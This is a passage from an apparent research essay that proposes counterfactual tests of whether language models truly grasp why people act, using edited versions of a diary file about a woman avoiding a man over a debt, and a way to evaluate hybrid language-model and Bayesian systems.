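The most informative part would be changing one fact at a time. In one version of the file, the woman has repaid the debt; in another, the man owes her money; in a third, he is on a different bus. A fourth keeps the debt but adds that she has never minded meeting him. In all four versions, a system that has learned when debts matter should stop giving the debt as her reason, or at least become much less confident in it. A system that has only learned to associate debts with avoidance would keep giving it. Since the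 volunteers' diaries cover only what really happened, people who know the volunteers well would have to judge the altered versions.

If models have learned what people treat as relevant, they should identify rare reasons nearly as accurately as common ones when the file supports both equally, and their explanations should change when the decisive fact changes. If they mainly reproduce common explanations, their accuracy should drop sharply as reasons become rarer, even when the file contains the decisive fact. They should also keep giving the common explanation after the researchers remove the fact that supported it. The comparison with strangers would show whether any drop is specific to language models or also occurs in humans who don't know the person.

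The same files could test the hybrids. For each decision, the researchers would record both whether the true reason was on the language model's list and whether it had the highest probability after Bayes' rule was applied. If the reason was usually on the list but ranked too low, better calculation would help. If it was usually missing, the system would have the same problem as a hand-written model of bus passengers that cannot represent a debt.
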